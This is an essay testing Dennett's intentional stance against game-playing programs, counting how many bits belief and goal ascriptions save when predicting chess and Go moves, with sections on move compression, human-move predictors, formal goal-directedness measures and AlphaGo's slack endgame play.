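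Lichess, a free chess site, had 680 million games to store in March 2018. Lichess' *Developer update* describes how its programmers ranked the legal moves by a few rough rules. Pawn promotions come first, then captures. Moves that put a valuable piece on a square defended by a pawn rank lower, and most of the remaining order comes from a table of which squares suit which pieces. Moves near the top get short codes, and unlikely moves get long ones. Cognetta's *The Lichess Game Compressor's Analysis of Game 1 of the World Championships* gives the average as about 4.4 bits a move.

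Chessbook, a program for studying openings, gets the figure down to 3.7 bits per move. Its developer explains in *Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move* (2024) that switching to a code that can use fractions of a bit cut the size by about a tenth. He also scored captures by the value of the pieces involved, and tuned the table of squares by trying about 100,000 small changes on a sample of 10,000 opening lines. The result isn't strictly comparable with Lichess's, because he was compressing openings and Lichess compresses whole games.

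These rankings assume sensible play but no particular beliefs. Lichess's code ranks the moves in a position the same way whoever is playing and whatever they have been trying to do for the last ten moves. Rationality matters indirectly, since players who want to win often capture things, but a programmer could have found the same rule by counting captures. So the drop from 5.11 bits to 4.4 roughly measures how much assuming general good sense saves. The claim that a player "thinks the attack is worth a pawn" is useful here only if it saves further bits.

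### How well models predict human moves

Neural networks trained on human games predict far better than these rankings. Researchers usually score them by move-matching, the share of positions in which the network's first choice is the move the person played.

Maia was the first well-known network of this kind. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero's design to train separate networks on the games of human players at different levels. These networks predicted between 46 and 52 per cent of the players' moves, while Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero predicted at most 46 per cent. Adding a tree search to Maia, which would normally improve its play, made its predictions worse.

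Lowering the estimate of rationality, the last step of the intentional procedure, therefore matters a great deal when predicting ordinary players. A predictor that keeps looking for the best move will miss many of the moves they choose.

Later networks have improved modestly on Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maia-3 matched the player's move in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, compared with 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 and 55.9 per cent for Allie, a much larger network combined with a search. No predictor could eliminate all the remaining error, because an amateur won't always make the same move when a position recurs, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) points out.

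*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) gives figures close to Dennett's "few candidates, usually right". On 1.1 million positions, the network's first choice matched the player's move 55.23 per cent of the time, and its first five choices included the move 90.95 per cent of the time. The five-choice figure rises from 86 per cent for players rated below 1100 to nearly 93 per cent for those in the 1900s, on a scale that runs from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest. With 35 legal moves, someone who knew only the five candidates and their success rate would need 2.99 more bits on average to identify the move. Knowing also that the first choice is right 55 per cent of the time would reduce that to 2.48 bits.

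The networks give every legal move its own probability, so we can calculate directly how many bits it takes to encode a move using those probabilities. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports Maia-3's average loss on games it had not trained on. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it comes to 1.64 bits a move for players rated 1000 and up, about what it takes to specify one of three equally likely moves. Dennett's ninety percent was therefore a good guess, at least for human players and a predictor as good as Maia-3.

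| Method | Moves described | Bits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering the legal moves (Chess Programming Wiki) | Sample of human games | 5.11 |
| Lichess's ranking (Cognetta) | Games on Lichess | about 4.4 |
| Chessbook's ranking (*Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move*) | Opening lines | 3.7 |
| Maia-3 (Carlson) | Players rated 1000 and up | 1.64 |
| Maia-3 (Carlson) | Players rated 3000 and up | 1.68 |
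| Maia-3 with Stockfish's search added (Carlson) | Players rated 3000 and up | 1.31 |

The last two rows suggest how much assuming rationality improves predictions when the players are very strong. Carlson took Maia-3's likeliest moves, had Stockfish score them, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. Among players rated above 3000, move-matching rose from 61.1 to 68.2 per cent. A smaller controlled comparison used two versions trained on identical data, differing only in whether they received the engine's scores. The scores reduced the loss by 2.3 per cent for players in the 2800s and by 9.6 per cent above 3000. Carlson found a similar pattern in Go. Search scores didn't improve predictions for amateurs but improved them by about 2 per cent for professionals, including those who played in 2014 and 2015, before they could have learned from strong Go programs.

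Working out the best move helps predict the moves of people who are good at finding it. But even players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move only about half the time. When they chose a different move, the engine's scores made the forecast about 4 per cent worse.

None of this yet measures what beliefs alone save. Carlson also gave each player 32 learned numbers to capture personal style, and for players rated above 2500 these saved only about 0.006 bits a move. But those numbers describe habits that last across many games, whereas a belief about an attack may last for ten moves. At 1.64 bits each, ten moves take about 16 bits. If a commentator picks the belief from a menu of 64, stating it takes six bits, so it would have to save more than a third of the bits needed for those moves to offset its own length.

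Stating the belief takes no extra bits, however, if the reader can infer it from moves already recorded. Earlier moves do carry some information. Otter's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 52.9 per cent when it was given the last twenty moves, and to 55.2 per cent when it was also given information about the clock. Some of the gain may come from plans that players were carrying out, but some surely comes from habit, since the combined improvement was largest in the first five moves, where people repeat the openings they know.

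### The cost of stating the predictor

The figures so far leave out the bits needed to describe the predictor itself, which Dennett's definition requires us to count. Take a predictor that occupies a million bytes, or 8 million bits, and saves 2.54 bits a move. It pays for itself after

$$\frac{8{,}000{,}000}{2.54} \approx 3.2 \text{ million moves}$$

or roughly 40,000 games. The version of Maia-3 that Carlson used has 23 million parameters. At 16 bits each that is 368 million bits, which it would recover from Lichess's 4.4-bit code after about 130 million moves. Human chess easily supplies that many, since the Lichess database holds more than 7.5 billion games, according to *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026).

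A single program's public record may be far too small for belief talk to save any bits. If AlphaZero made 60 moves in each of its 1,000 match games against Stockfish, a plain list of those moves takes about 308,000 bits. A million-byte predictor takes 8 million bits, so using one can't shorten the record. On this record alone, attributing beliefs to AlphaZero would fail the test, however well those beliefs predicted its moves.

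Counting AlphaZero's dispositions as well as its recorded games would remove this limit. It also seems unfair to count the whole predictor as part of AlphaZero's description. Most of the million bytes would be general knowledge of how to find good chess moves, which helps to predict every competent player, so only the ascriptions specific to AlphaZero should count. A 200-byte summary of its preferences is 1,600 bits, and saving 0.03 bits a move over 60,000 moves would more than offset that.

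Someone could instead copy the network's weights and run the program, which leaves no errors to correct. But the weights are very long. Monroe and colleagues describe a network for Leela Chess Zero with 191 million parameters, which come to about 3.06 billion bits at 16 bits each. For a record of n moves, the million-byte predictor and the weights cost the same when

$$8{,}000{,}000 + 2.59\,n = 3{,}056{,}000{,}000$$

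which gives an n of about 1.18 billion. The description in terms of beliefs is shorter for any record smaller than that, and the weights are shorter for a larger one. Even the plain list of moves stays shorter than the weights for the first 600 million moves or so. The weights also predict just one player, while the chess knowledge in the other predictor can be reused.

### When the program is the stronger player

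So far the predictor has been able to pick out good candidate moves, but a person trying to predict AlphaZero often can't. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains why, using IBM's Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a person who plays worse than the program can't predict all its moves without a machine's help.

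Dennett never asked for exact predictions, so this doesn't refute him. But it could make the shortlist less useful, because a weaker player will leave out some strong moves whose point is hard to see. In the worked example, each omitted move that the program plays takes 8.30 bits to record. Once the program plays moves from outside the list more than half the time, recording the moves without any theory of what the program wants would take fewer bits.

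Lichess's code usually needs 4.4 bits a move, but Cognetta found that it needed 4.98 for Gukesh Dommaraju's moves and 5.21 for Ding Liren's in the first game of the 2024 world championship. Gukesh played the code's top-ranked move only 6 times out of 42, and Ding played it twice. The code ranked one of Ding's knight moves 47th of 49 and took 14 bits to encode it, when numbering the legal moves would have taken six. Cognetta presents these real figures in a joke commentary in which the champions blunder by ignoring the compressor's advice. He also built a program that chose its moves by the code's ranking, and it never won a game.

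One game is weak evidence, and strong players are not generally hard to predict. Otter matched 56.8 per cent of moves by players rated above 2000, but only 49.5 per cent of moves by those rated below 1100. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players are hard to predict because they are inconsistent, which no model can fix, whereas strong players are consistent but have subtler reasons for their moves. That would explain why making the network larger helped much more with strong players than with weak ones. Players are harder to predict when they are much stronger than the predictor, so the difficulty should be greatest when a person tries to predict AlphaZero.

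One reply is to predict the result instead of the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess the same move for both in any position, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn but knows where the drive will end. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that the better we think a program is, the more confident we become of the result and the less confident of its next move.

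A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to the hole, yet nobody thinks gravity is a genius. Another answered that someone who knows how the ball may bounce at each point can work out that it will reach the bottom without thinking about any goal. One has to know that Kasparov is trying to win, however, to predict that he will.

Predicting the result saves very few bits, though. A game has three possible results, so if they seemed equally likely beforehand, a perfect forecast would save only log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. Someone who knew the totals of AlphaZero's match with Stockfish in advance (155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses) would have needed about 0.67 bits a game to record the results, a saving of 0.91. By comparison, a shortlist that is right nine times in ten saves about 150 bits over 60 moves. A forecast of the result also doesn't depend on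 particular beliefs, because it would be the same for any program equally strong and equally keen to win.

Dennett would do better to reply that belief talk predicts broad features of the play. He argued in 1981 that the intentional stance is good at this. Nobody can foresee a stock trader's exact purchases, but one may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today. Similarly, one might predict that AlphaZero will keep the queens on the board for the next ten moves because it values its attack. If the odds would otherwise be even, and such forecasts are right nine times in ten, each one saves 0.53 bits. That is still much less than the shortlist saves, but a club player can make the forecast without being able to find any of AlphaZero's moves. Unlike the forecast of a win, it also depends on the belief about the attack.

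The remaining reply is to use another engine to predict the moves. Monroe and colleagues trained a small network, with 4 million parameters, on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela used a 100-million-parameter network and searched 600 positions a move, but the small network's first choice matched the search's preferred move 58.5 per cent of the time. Even if the small network had spread the remaining probability evenly over 34 other moves, recording Leela's choices would have taken 3.09 bits each, a saving of about two bits. A perfect score was impossible because Leela's self-play involves some randomness and many positions have several good moves.

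Even an engine's own choice of move at one search depth doesn't fully predict its choice at a greater depth. Carlson had Stockfish pick the best of Maia-3's candidate moves twice, the second time with a deeper search that used about fifteen times as much computation, and the two searches agreed in 67.8 per cent of positions.

Dennett's definition permits this reply because it does not require the predictor to be a person. Someone who uses Stockfish to predict AlphaZero's moves still treats AlphaZero as a rational player, and Stockfish supplies the foresight the person lacks. But the prediction then attributes to AlphaZero only knowledge of the position and a desire to win, which are true of every strong program. To justify attributing a more specific belief, such as that the attack is worth a pawn, an interpreter would have to show that adding it to Stockfish's forecast reduces the number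 of bits needed to record AlphaZero's moves.

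## Formal measures of agency and rival readings of the same play

Since 2018 several groups have tried to turn the intentional stance into a way to calculate, from a program's behavior, how well a given goal explains it. Most of their measures cover only goals and take the program's beliefs as given. They also allow two people to explain the same moves by different goals, if one treats as mistakes what the other treats as good play.

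### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. We can describe it as a device, by stating its outputs directly as a function of what has happened so far ("when there is a wall in front, turn right"), or as an agent, by naming a goal and working out which outputs would achieve it. One of their examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program from before AlphaZero, whose policy network plays well even without search. Describing the network as a device takes a long list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes little more than saying that it wants to win at Go.

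"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" offers devices as a counterpart to Dennett's physical stance and leaves out the design stance. But its devices seem closer to the design stance, because a rule for turning at walls, for example, ignores what the system is made of and assumes that it works properly.

To compare the descriptions, they combine the predictions of many possible devices into one weighted average, and those of many possible agents into another. Let D be the probability that the device average gives to the observed outputs, and A the probability that the agent average gives. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

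$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

If the agent predictions give the outputs probability A and the device predictions give them probability D, recording the outputs takes −log₂ A bits with the agent predictions and −log₂ D bits with the device predictions, so each bit the agent description saves doubles the odds in its favour. Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on which devices and goals the observer considered beforehand.

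They tried this on a triangle moving through a maze with four coloured balloons. A device in this maze responds only to its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some probability of a random error at each step. The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths and calculated both descriptions. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the results were these:

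| Path | Device description | Agent description |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| In circles, 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| At random, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The agent description needs fewer bits than the device description even for the path that takes nearly twice as long as necessary, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. For the path that changes direction, it needs fewer bits only because the agents in that test could occasionally switch goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent description would have needed 132.9 bits, more than the device description.

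For the random path, the formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device. But a plain list of the 100 moves, with four options each, takes 200 bits, fewer than either description. Both descriptions therefore fail Dennett's test for a real pattern, and the 92 per cent only compares them with each other. Including the plain list as a third competitor would be truer to Dennett.

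The agent figures count the bits needed to pick a balloon and allow for errors, but not those needed to describe the maze or the method of finding the shortest route. In chess, the equivalent of that method is most of what a predictor has to know. Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal version of their measure, which admits every computable device and weights each by the length of its program. Some of those devices consist of a planner with a goal written into it, so an agent description can be shorter than a device description by at most the length of the planner. A chess search program can be short if its running time is unlimited. They therefore suggest penalising computation time as well. Because that penalty would apply to planning by devices but not by agents, they propose a handicap for agents too, such as counting the length of each goal twice.

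The weakest part of the model is how it treats the agents' errors. When an agent errs, it is equally likely to make any of the wrong moves, whereas a club player facing a grandmaster is plainly trying to win and loses by overlooking things. The general theory allows an agent to be mistaken about its surroundings and to learn from experience, but every agent in the experiments knows the true maze, so an observer never has to ascribe a false belief.

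### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the contest with devices and ask how much better a supposed goal predicts a policy than chance does. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. Since a player can pursue a goal well or badly, they need a model of play at every level of skill. For each average utility that a player could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. In the environments they study, such a policy gives an action a in state s a probability proportional to

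$$e^{\beta\, Q(s,a)}$$

Here Q is roughly the utility to expect after the action, and β measures how reliably the player picks good actions. At β = 0 the play is random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the predictive gain over chance at the best-fitting β:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

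In this formula π is the policy under study, π_β is the model policy, and n_t is the number of actions available at step t.

Suppose a program has four legal moves, one of which wins, and it plays the winning move 90 per cent of the time. Recording its choice without any theory takes two bits. The best-fitting model gives the winning move a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 1/30, so recording the choice takes

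$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{30} = 0.63 \text{ bits}$$

The goal of winning therefore predicts the play 1.37 bits better than chance. A program that searches for a win gets the same score as one that looks up stored replies if both make the same choices, because the formula uses only the choices.

The score also stays at 1.37 regardless of how the errors are distributed. Suppose every time the program errs, it takes the same poisoned knight. An observer who thought the program sometimes believed the knight was safe could predict which error it would make, and would gain another 0.16 bits. MEG cannot represent that belief because it calculates Q from the moves' actual consequences.

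Oddly, a program that never played the winning move would score 0.42 bits for the goal of winning, because the formula allows a negative β, which describes a player trying to lose. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such cases a minus sign could fix this.

Their experiments used CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must travel beside a cliff to a goal square while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They measured MEG both for the reward that the policy was meant to earn and for a utility function that a neural network had fitted to predict the policy. When a policy acted at random one time in ten, MEG was 3.5 bits for the intended reward and 37.7 bits for the fitted utility function. The likely reason is that the best-fitting model must earn the same average reward as the real policy. Random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of reward, so a model that earns equally little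 is nearly random. Similarly, a chess program that played one random move in ten would lose most of its games against strong opponents and score poorly for the goal of winning, even if its other moves were excellent.

A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured policies that played perfectly. The score for the true reward fell from 54.5 bits to 24.2 with three squares and 27.3 with four. As more policies succeed at a task, success becomes weaker evidence that a policy aims at it. The fitted goal still scored between 46 and 51 bits, because the perfect policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching the nearest squares predicts that behaviour better than the reward the policy was actually maximising.

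MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, then some goal about that state predicts the actions at least as well as any goal about the outcome. In chess, a program's first forty moves affect the result only through the position they lead to, provided later play depends only on that position. This makes it hard to show that the program wants to win, because some goal about the position at move forty always predicts those moves at least as well. The goal about positions might have to assign a value to every possible position, but MEG doesn't penalise complicated goals. If goals may refer to the program's own moves, the problem is worse, because any program that never varies its choices gets the maximum score for the goal of playing exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the observer choose in advance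 which variables the goal may concern, and they mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. It compares how likely a policy is to arise from picking a random goal and finding a near-optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from picking a policy at random. In 10,000 small random environments, a simple classifier could often tell the two kinds of policy apart, mostly by checking whether the policy got stuck repeating one state. The paper also compares policies for sparse rewards, which arrive in only a few states, with policies for rewards spread everywhere. AlphaZero's reward is about as sparse as possible, since it arrives only when the game ends. A high score on this measure would show that AlphaZero has some distant goal, but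 not what that goal is or what AlphaZero believes.

### Ascribing beliefs along with goals

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reintroduce belief by ascribing it together with the goal. Their approach, which they call "as-if" agency, leaves open whether the system is really an agent. An observer imagines what they call a teleo-environment, a world that receives the system's actions, supplies what the system senses, and sends a success signal that the system can't see. The observer may ascribe this teleo-environment to the system if no other behaviour would give a better chance of at least one success there.

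The imagined world need not resemble the real one, so the ascribed beliefs can be false. If a program takes a poisoned knight and gets mated, an observer can explain the capture by imagining a world in which White's rook cannot reach the mating square. The drawback is that nobody can separate the belief from the goal, because the imagined world contains both. Dennett's procedure, by contrast, ascribes information in one step and goals in the next.

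McGregor and colleagues also work out how the ascribed beliefs should change over time. They prove that a system that is optimal for one imagined world will, after its next observation, be optimal for an updated version of it. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also act as if it had not yet succeeded. Suppose the first step has a nine in ten chance of bringing success and leading to world X, and otherwise leads to world Y without success. The system can't tell which world it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first one in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should always choose B, as though it were certain of being in Y. It is ignoring the cases in which its choice no longer matters, but an observer who inferred its beliefs from its actions would conclude that it had badly misjudged the odds.

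The most damaging result for any behavioural test of agency is easy to prove. For every deterministic policy, there is an imagined world in which it is the only optimal one, because any other action would permanently ruin the chance of success. An observer can therefore interpret a rock as an agent that believes it must lie still. McGregor, timorl and Virgo give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) and use them to question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues hoped.

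Dennett's compression test rules out trivial beliefs such as "I must play exactly these moves", which is no shorter than the moves themselves. Shortening it to "I must play whatever this program plays" doesn't help, because all the compression then comes from the program. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank ascriptions, and agree that these trivial ones would rarely be useful.

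They also acknowledge a gap that matters more in chess than in most settings. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number is 49. An imagined world can't represent the difference between these beliefs, because both describe the same situation. Likewise, a player may know where every piece stands and how it moves and still not know that there is a mate in three. The framework can't represent the player as simply not having worked this out, so it can explain the resulting blunder only by changing the facts or rules of the imagined world, or by restricting the policies the player could have followed.

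### The observer's choice of frame

Each of these calculations requires someone to decide first what the system is and what its goals can be about. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such decisions are unavoidable. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

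Abel and colleagues' points apply to AlphaZero. An observer could draw the boundary around the network alone or around the network and the search together, and the two can select different moves. Whether AlphaZero adapts during a match also depends on the definition of adapting. It replies differently to different moves, but its parameters stay fixed, so it will treat the same position the same way next week. The researchers also remark that one could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A further principle is needed to rule out such goals, and they mention Dennett's appeal to usefulness as one candidate.

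Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their examples, a mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just something yellow, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. They also object that MEG suits a lone agent in a world of fixed probabilities, whereas two mice competing for one piece of cheese must each guess what the other will do. This objection applies to chess, because an observer calculating Q must assume how the opponent will reply, and a trap that is foolish against a grandmaster may be the best try against a beginner.

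Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness records only the fit between a formal model and a system. Dennett could accept this and still call the result objective. Once two observers agree to predict the moves of AlphaZero with its search, against a stated opponent, using the goal of winning, they will calculate the same number, even though they could have chosen another frame. Several frames may give good scores, however, and Dennett explained in 1991 what he thought should follow when they do.

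### Ella's two interpreters

In "Real Patterns", Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. They agree on the general shape of her mind but not on every detail. His sample details include a belief about chess, that "she should get her queen out early". When they bet on what Ella will do, they are usually both right and sometimes both wrong. In the remaining cases one wins and the other loses, but these wins and losses may follow no pattern that either could use to improve.

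Brown and Jones can differ on serious matters. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself and Jones that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett denies that this must show Brown's interpretation to be better overall. Jones can count the failure as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. Someone who examined Ella closely in her final moments would no doubt have sided with Brown, but only by giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed one.

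Dennett doesn't let an interpreter explain everything away. If Jones has to say that Ella thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and then invent another fantasy to explain that, his interpretation is wrong. But when two interpretations are both compact and reliable in the long run, Dennett holds that both patterns are real and that no deeper fact makes one the true account of her beliefs.

A footnote describes a case even closer to game-playing programs. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but disagree about what it is computing, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. Betting can't settle the disagreement, because both would place the same bets. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is "has no answer".

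### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this difficulty is. They divide an account of a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. The account fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. They assume the observer knows π completely, so further observation can't help.

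Any reward then fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple accounts, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough. Applied to AlphaGo, their argument produces three strange accounts:

- AlphaGo wants nothing, and its planner produces the moves regardless.
- AlphaGo wants only to play exactly the moves it plays, and its planner takes whatever reward the next move offers.
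- AlphaGo wants to avoid exactly the moves it plays, and its planner always picks the move with the lowest reward.

Anyone with a fitting p and R can calculate π, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each strange account adds only a few instructions to that description, which puts it among the simplest possible accounts. The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Someone could cheat by inventing a language with the sensible account built in.

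A similar trick works on the sensible account, in which AlphaGo wants to win and plays well. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner gives an AlphaGo that wants to lose and pursues this goal as badly as possible. The moves are identical and the description is barely longer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that for human beings the sensible account is considerably longer than the strange ones, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. This seems less of a problem for a very strong program. A perfect player's moves follow from the rules and the wish to win, so the sensible account would be about as short as any other, including the reversed one.

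They conclude that people who agree about each other's wants must share assumptions not learned from behaviour. Dennett's method begins with such an assumption, that the system is rational. This excludes the reading in which AlphaGo wants to lose but plays badly. Excluding it doesn't hinder prediction, because a predictor using that reading would have to find the best move for winning and then relabel it as the worst move for losing. The assumption gives less guidance in the final step of Dennett's procedure, where the predictor starts to allow for flaws, because an unexpected move may then show either a flaw in the program or a different goal.

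### AlphaGo's slack moves

In endgames where it was comfortably ahead, for example, AlphaGo often gave away points for no visible reason and won by less than it could have. These moves were mistakes if its goal was to win by as much as possible, but they made sense if its goal was only to win, because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by twenty.

MEG can compare the two readings. Suppose AlphaGo is winning late in a game and has 20 legal moves, which lead to 20 evenly spaced margins, ten of them wins and ten losses. Suppose also that it picks among the ten winning moves without regard to the margin. If we assume its goal is to win, we can rule out half the moves, which improves prediction by one bit over a uniform guess. If we assume its goal is a large margin, prediction improves by only 0.59 bits, even at the best-fitting β, because we would wrongly expect AlphaGo to prefer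 the biggest win. On these invented numbers, AlphaGo's slack moves favour the reading on which it cares only about winning, which is the reading most Go players would have expected.

Someone could improve the losing interpretation, that AlphaGo wants a large margin, by adding a flaw, such as that it becomes careless about points once it is nearly sure of winning. This version predicts the same moves and also saves one bit, though it is penalized a few bits for taking slightly longer to state. The two interpreters would then be like Dennett's pair, who agree on all of a machine's outputs but disagree about which are errors.

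Go players argued about how far the two goals differ. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* (2016), Bill Spight maintained that a player generally maximises the chance of winning by maximising territory. Another player replied that this was clearly false, since greed can be punished, and Spight answered that a player whose greed is punished hasn't maximised territory. If Spight is right, the two readings agree through most of a game and diverge mainly when the result is nearly certain. One suggestion in the thread was that the program should choose the larger margin whenever two moves had almost equal chances of winning. The extra points might protect it against something it had overlooked, so even a player who cares only about winning would have some reason not to give points away.

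Reading a program as trying to win doesn't make every odd move a good one, either. In *Challenge Match*, Fan, Gu and Zhou discuss the last game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had a fighting group that could have decided the game if it escaped, but at move 58 it made an exchange that killed the group. The choice was foolish by human standards, yet AlphaGo's estimate of its chances hardly changed. The dead stones later helped it in a corner, its estimate passed 70 per cent by move 68, and it won. Fan and colleagues still allow that it may have missed a chance to finish the game. If so, move 58 was a mistake on both readings, and AlphaGo's estimate failed to reflect the loss.

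KataGo changes the reading because its search uses the expected score as well as the chance of winning. Wu gave the score a limited weight, so extra points matter, but less than winning the game. A move that gives up five points without making the win safer is therefore a mistake for KataGo, even if the same move was sensible for AlphaGo. If KataGo's network forecast the score but its search ignored the forecast, KataGo would have information about points but no preference for them.

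This suggests that people could settle such disputes by looking up what the designers rewarded. The training for AlphaGo's value estimate distinguished only wins from losses and did not discourage narrow wins. That is good evidence for reading AlphaGo as wanting only to win, and it provides a standard for what counts as an error, which Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour. It also makes the reading of AlphaGo as a careless margin-seeker look contrived, since the training gives no reason to expect a desire for points.

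For Dennett, however, the training objective doesn't settle which goal a program has, because he holds that the truth of an ascription depends on how well it predicts behaviour. In CliffWorld, a goal fitted to a policy's behaviour sometimes predicted that behaviour much better than the reward the policy was optimal for. AlphaGo also had more than one objective. DeepMind first trained its policy network to imitate expert human players, who may care about points for their own sake, and then trained it to win. Some of those human habits may have survived the later training, and if so, the goal of winning would not predict them.

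A better test is to change the circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour in new situations where a spurious one fails. An experimenter could take an endgame in which an AlphaGo-like program leads by ten points and gives some away, then rearrange a few stones so that it leads by only half a point. If the program wants only to win, it should stop giving points away. If it misjudges small endgame moves, it should keep giving them away and lose. This would distinguish a desire to win from incompetence at counting points. It wouldn't refute an interpreter who says that AlphaGo wants a large margin and is careless only when safely ahead, because that interpreter also expects the program to stop giving points away when its lead is small. Dennett would say that if two such readings agree on every position anyone could set up, and are about equally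 short, there is no further fact about which is right.

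## Thermostats, lookup tables and the charge that the test is too easy

A dispute over whether AlphaGo wanted to win or wanted a large margin assumes that AlphaGo can want things. Many of Dennett's critics object to that assumption. They say that if a thing counts as a believer whenever ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well, the test is too easy, because things that obviously have no beliefs pass it.

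### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett supplied many of the awkward examples himself. "True Believers" points out that the intentional strategy works on clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that danger has passed. It also works on apple trees, since people who live with late spring storms should plant varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. Dennett saw no point in sorting such cases into real believers and things that people merely find it useful to treat as believers, because he thought the task would either never end or end with an arbitrary ruling.

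Dennett did exclude the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put. He rejects the ascription because it yields no prediction that people didn't already have. They knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit. Counting bits gives the same result, since "it stays where it is" predicts everything the lectern does and is shorter than the account of its belief and desire.

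A thermostat is harder to exclude, because it does something. "It will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough" is a correct prediction that a person can make without knowing how the device works. Suppose someone records once a minute, for a day, whether a thermostat has the heating on. The plain list takes 1,440 bits. Anyone who has the temperatures can rebuild the list from the statement that the thermostat wants the room to be between 19 and 21 degrees and believes what its sensor registers. This statement takes far fewer bits than the list, so the ascription meets Dennett's definition of a real pattern. But the mechanical rule "on below 19, off above 21" also rebuilds the list and needs the same two numbers, so talking about beliefs saves no bits over describing the switch. Dennett accepts the thermostat anyway, though he calls it about as degenerate a case as could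 hold anyone's attention.

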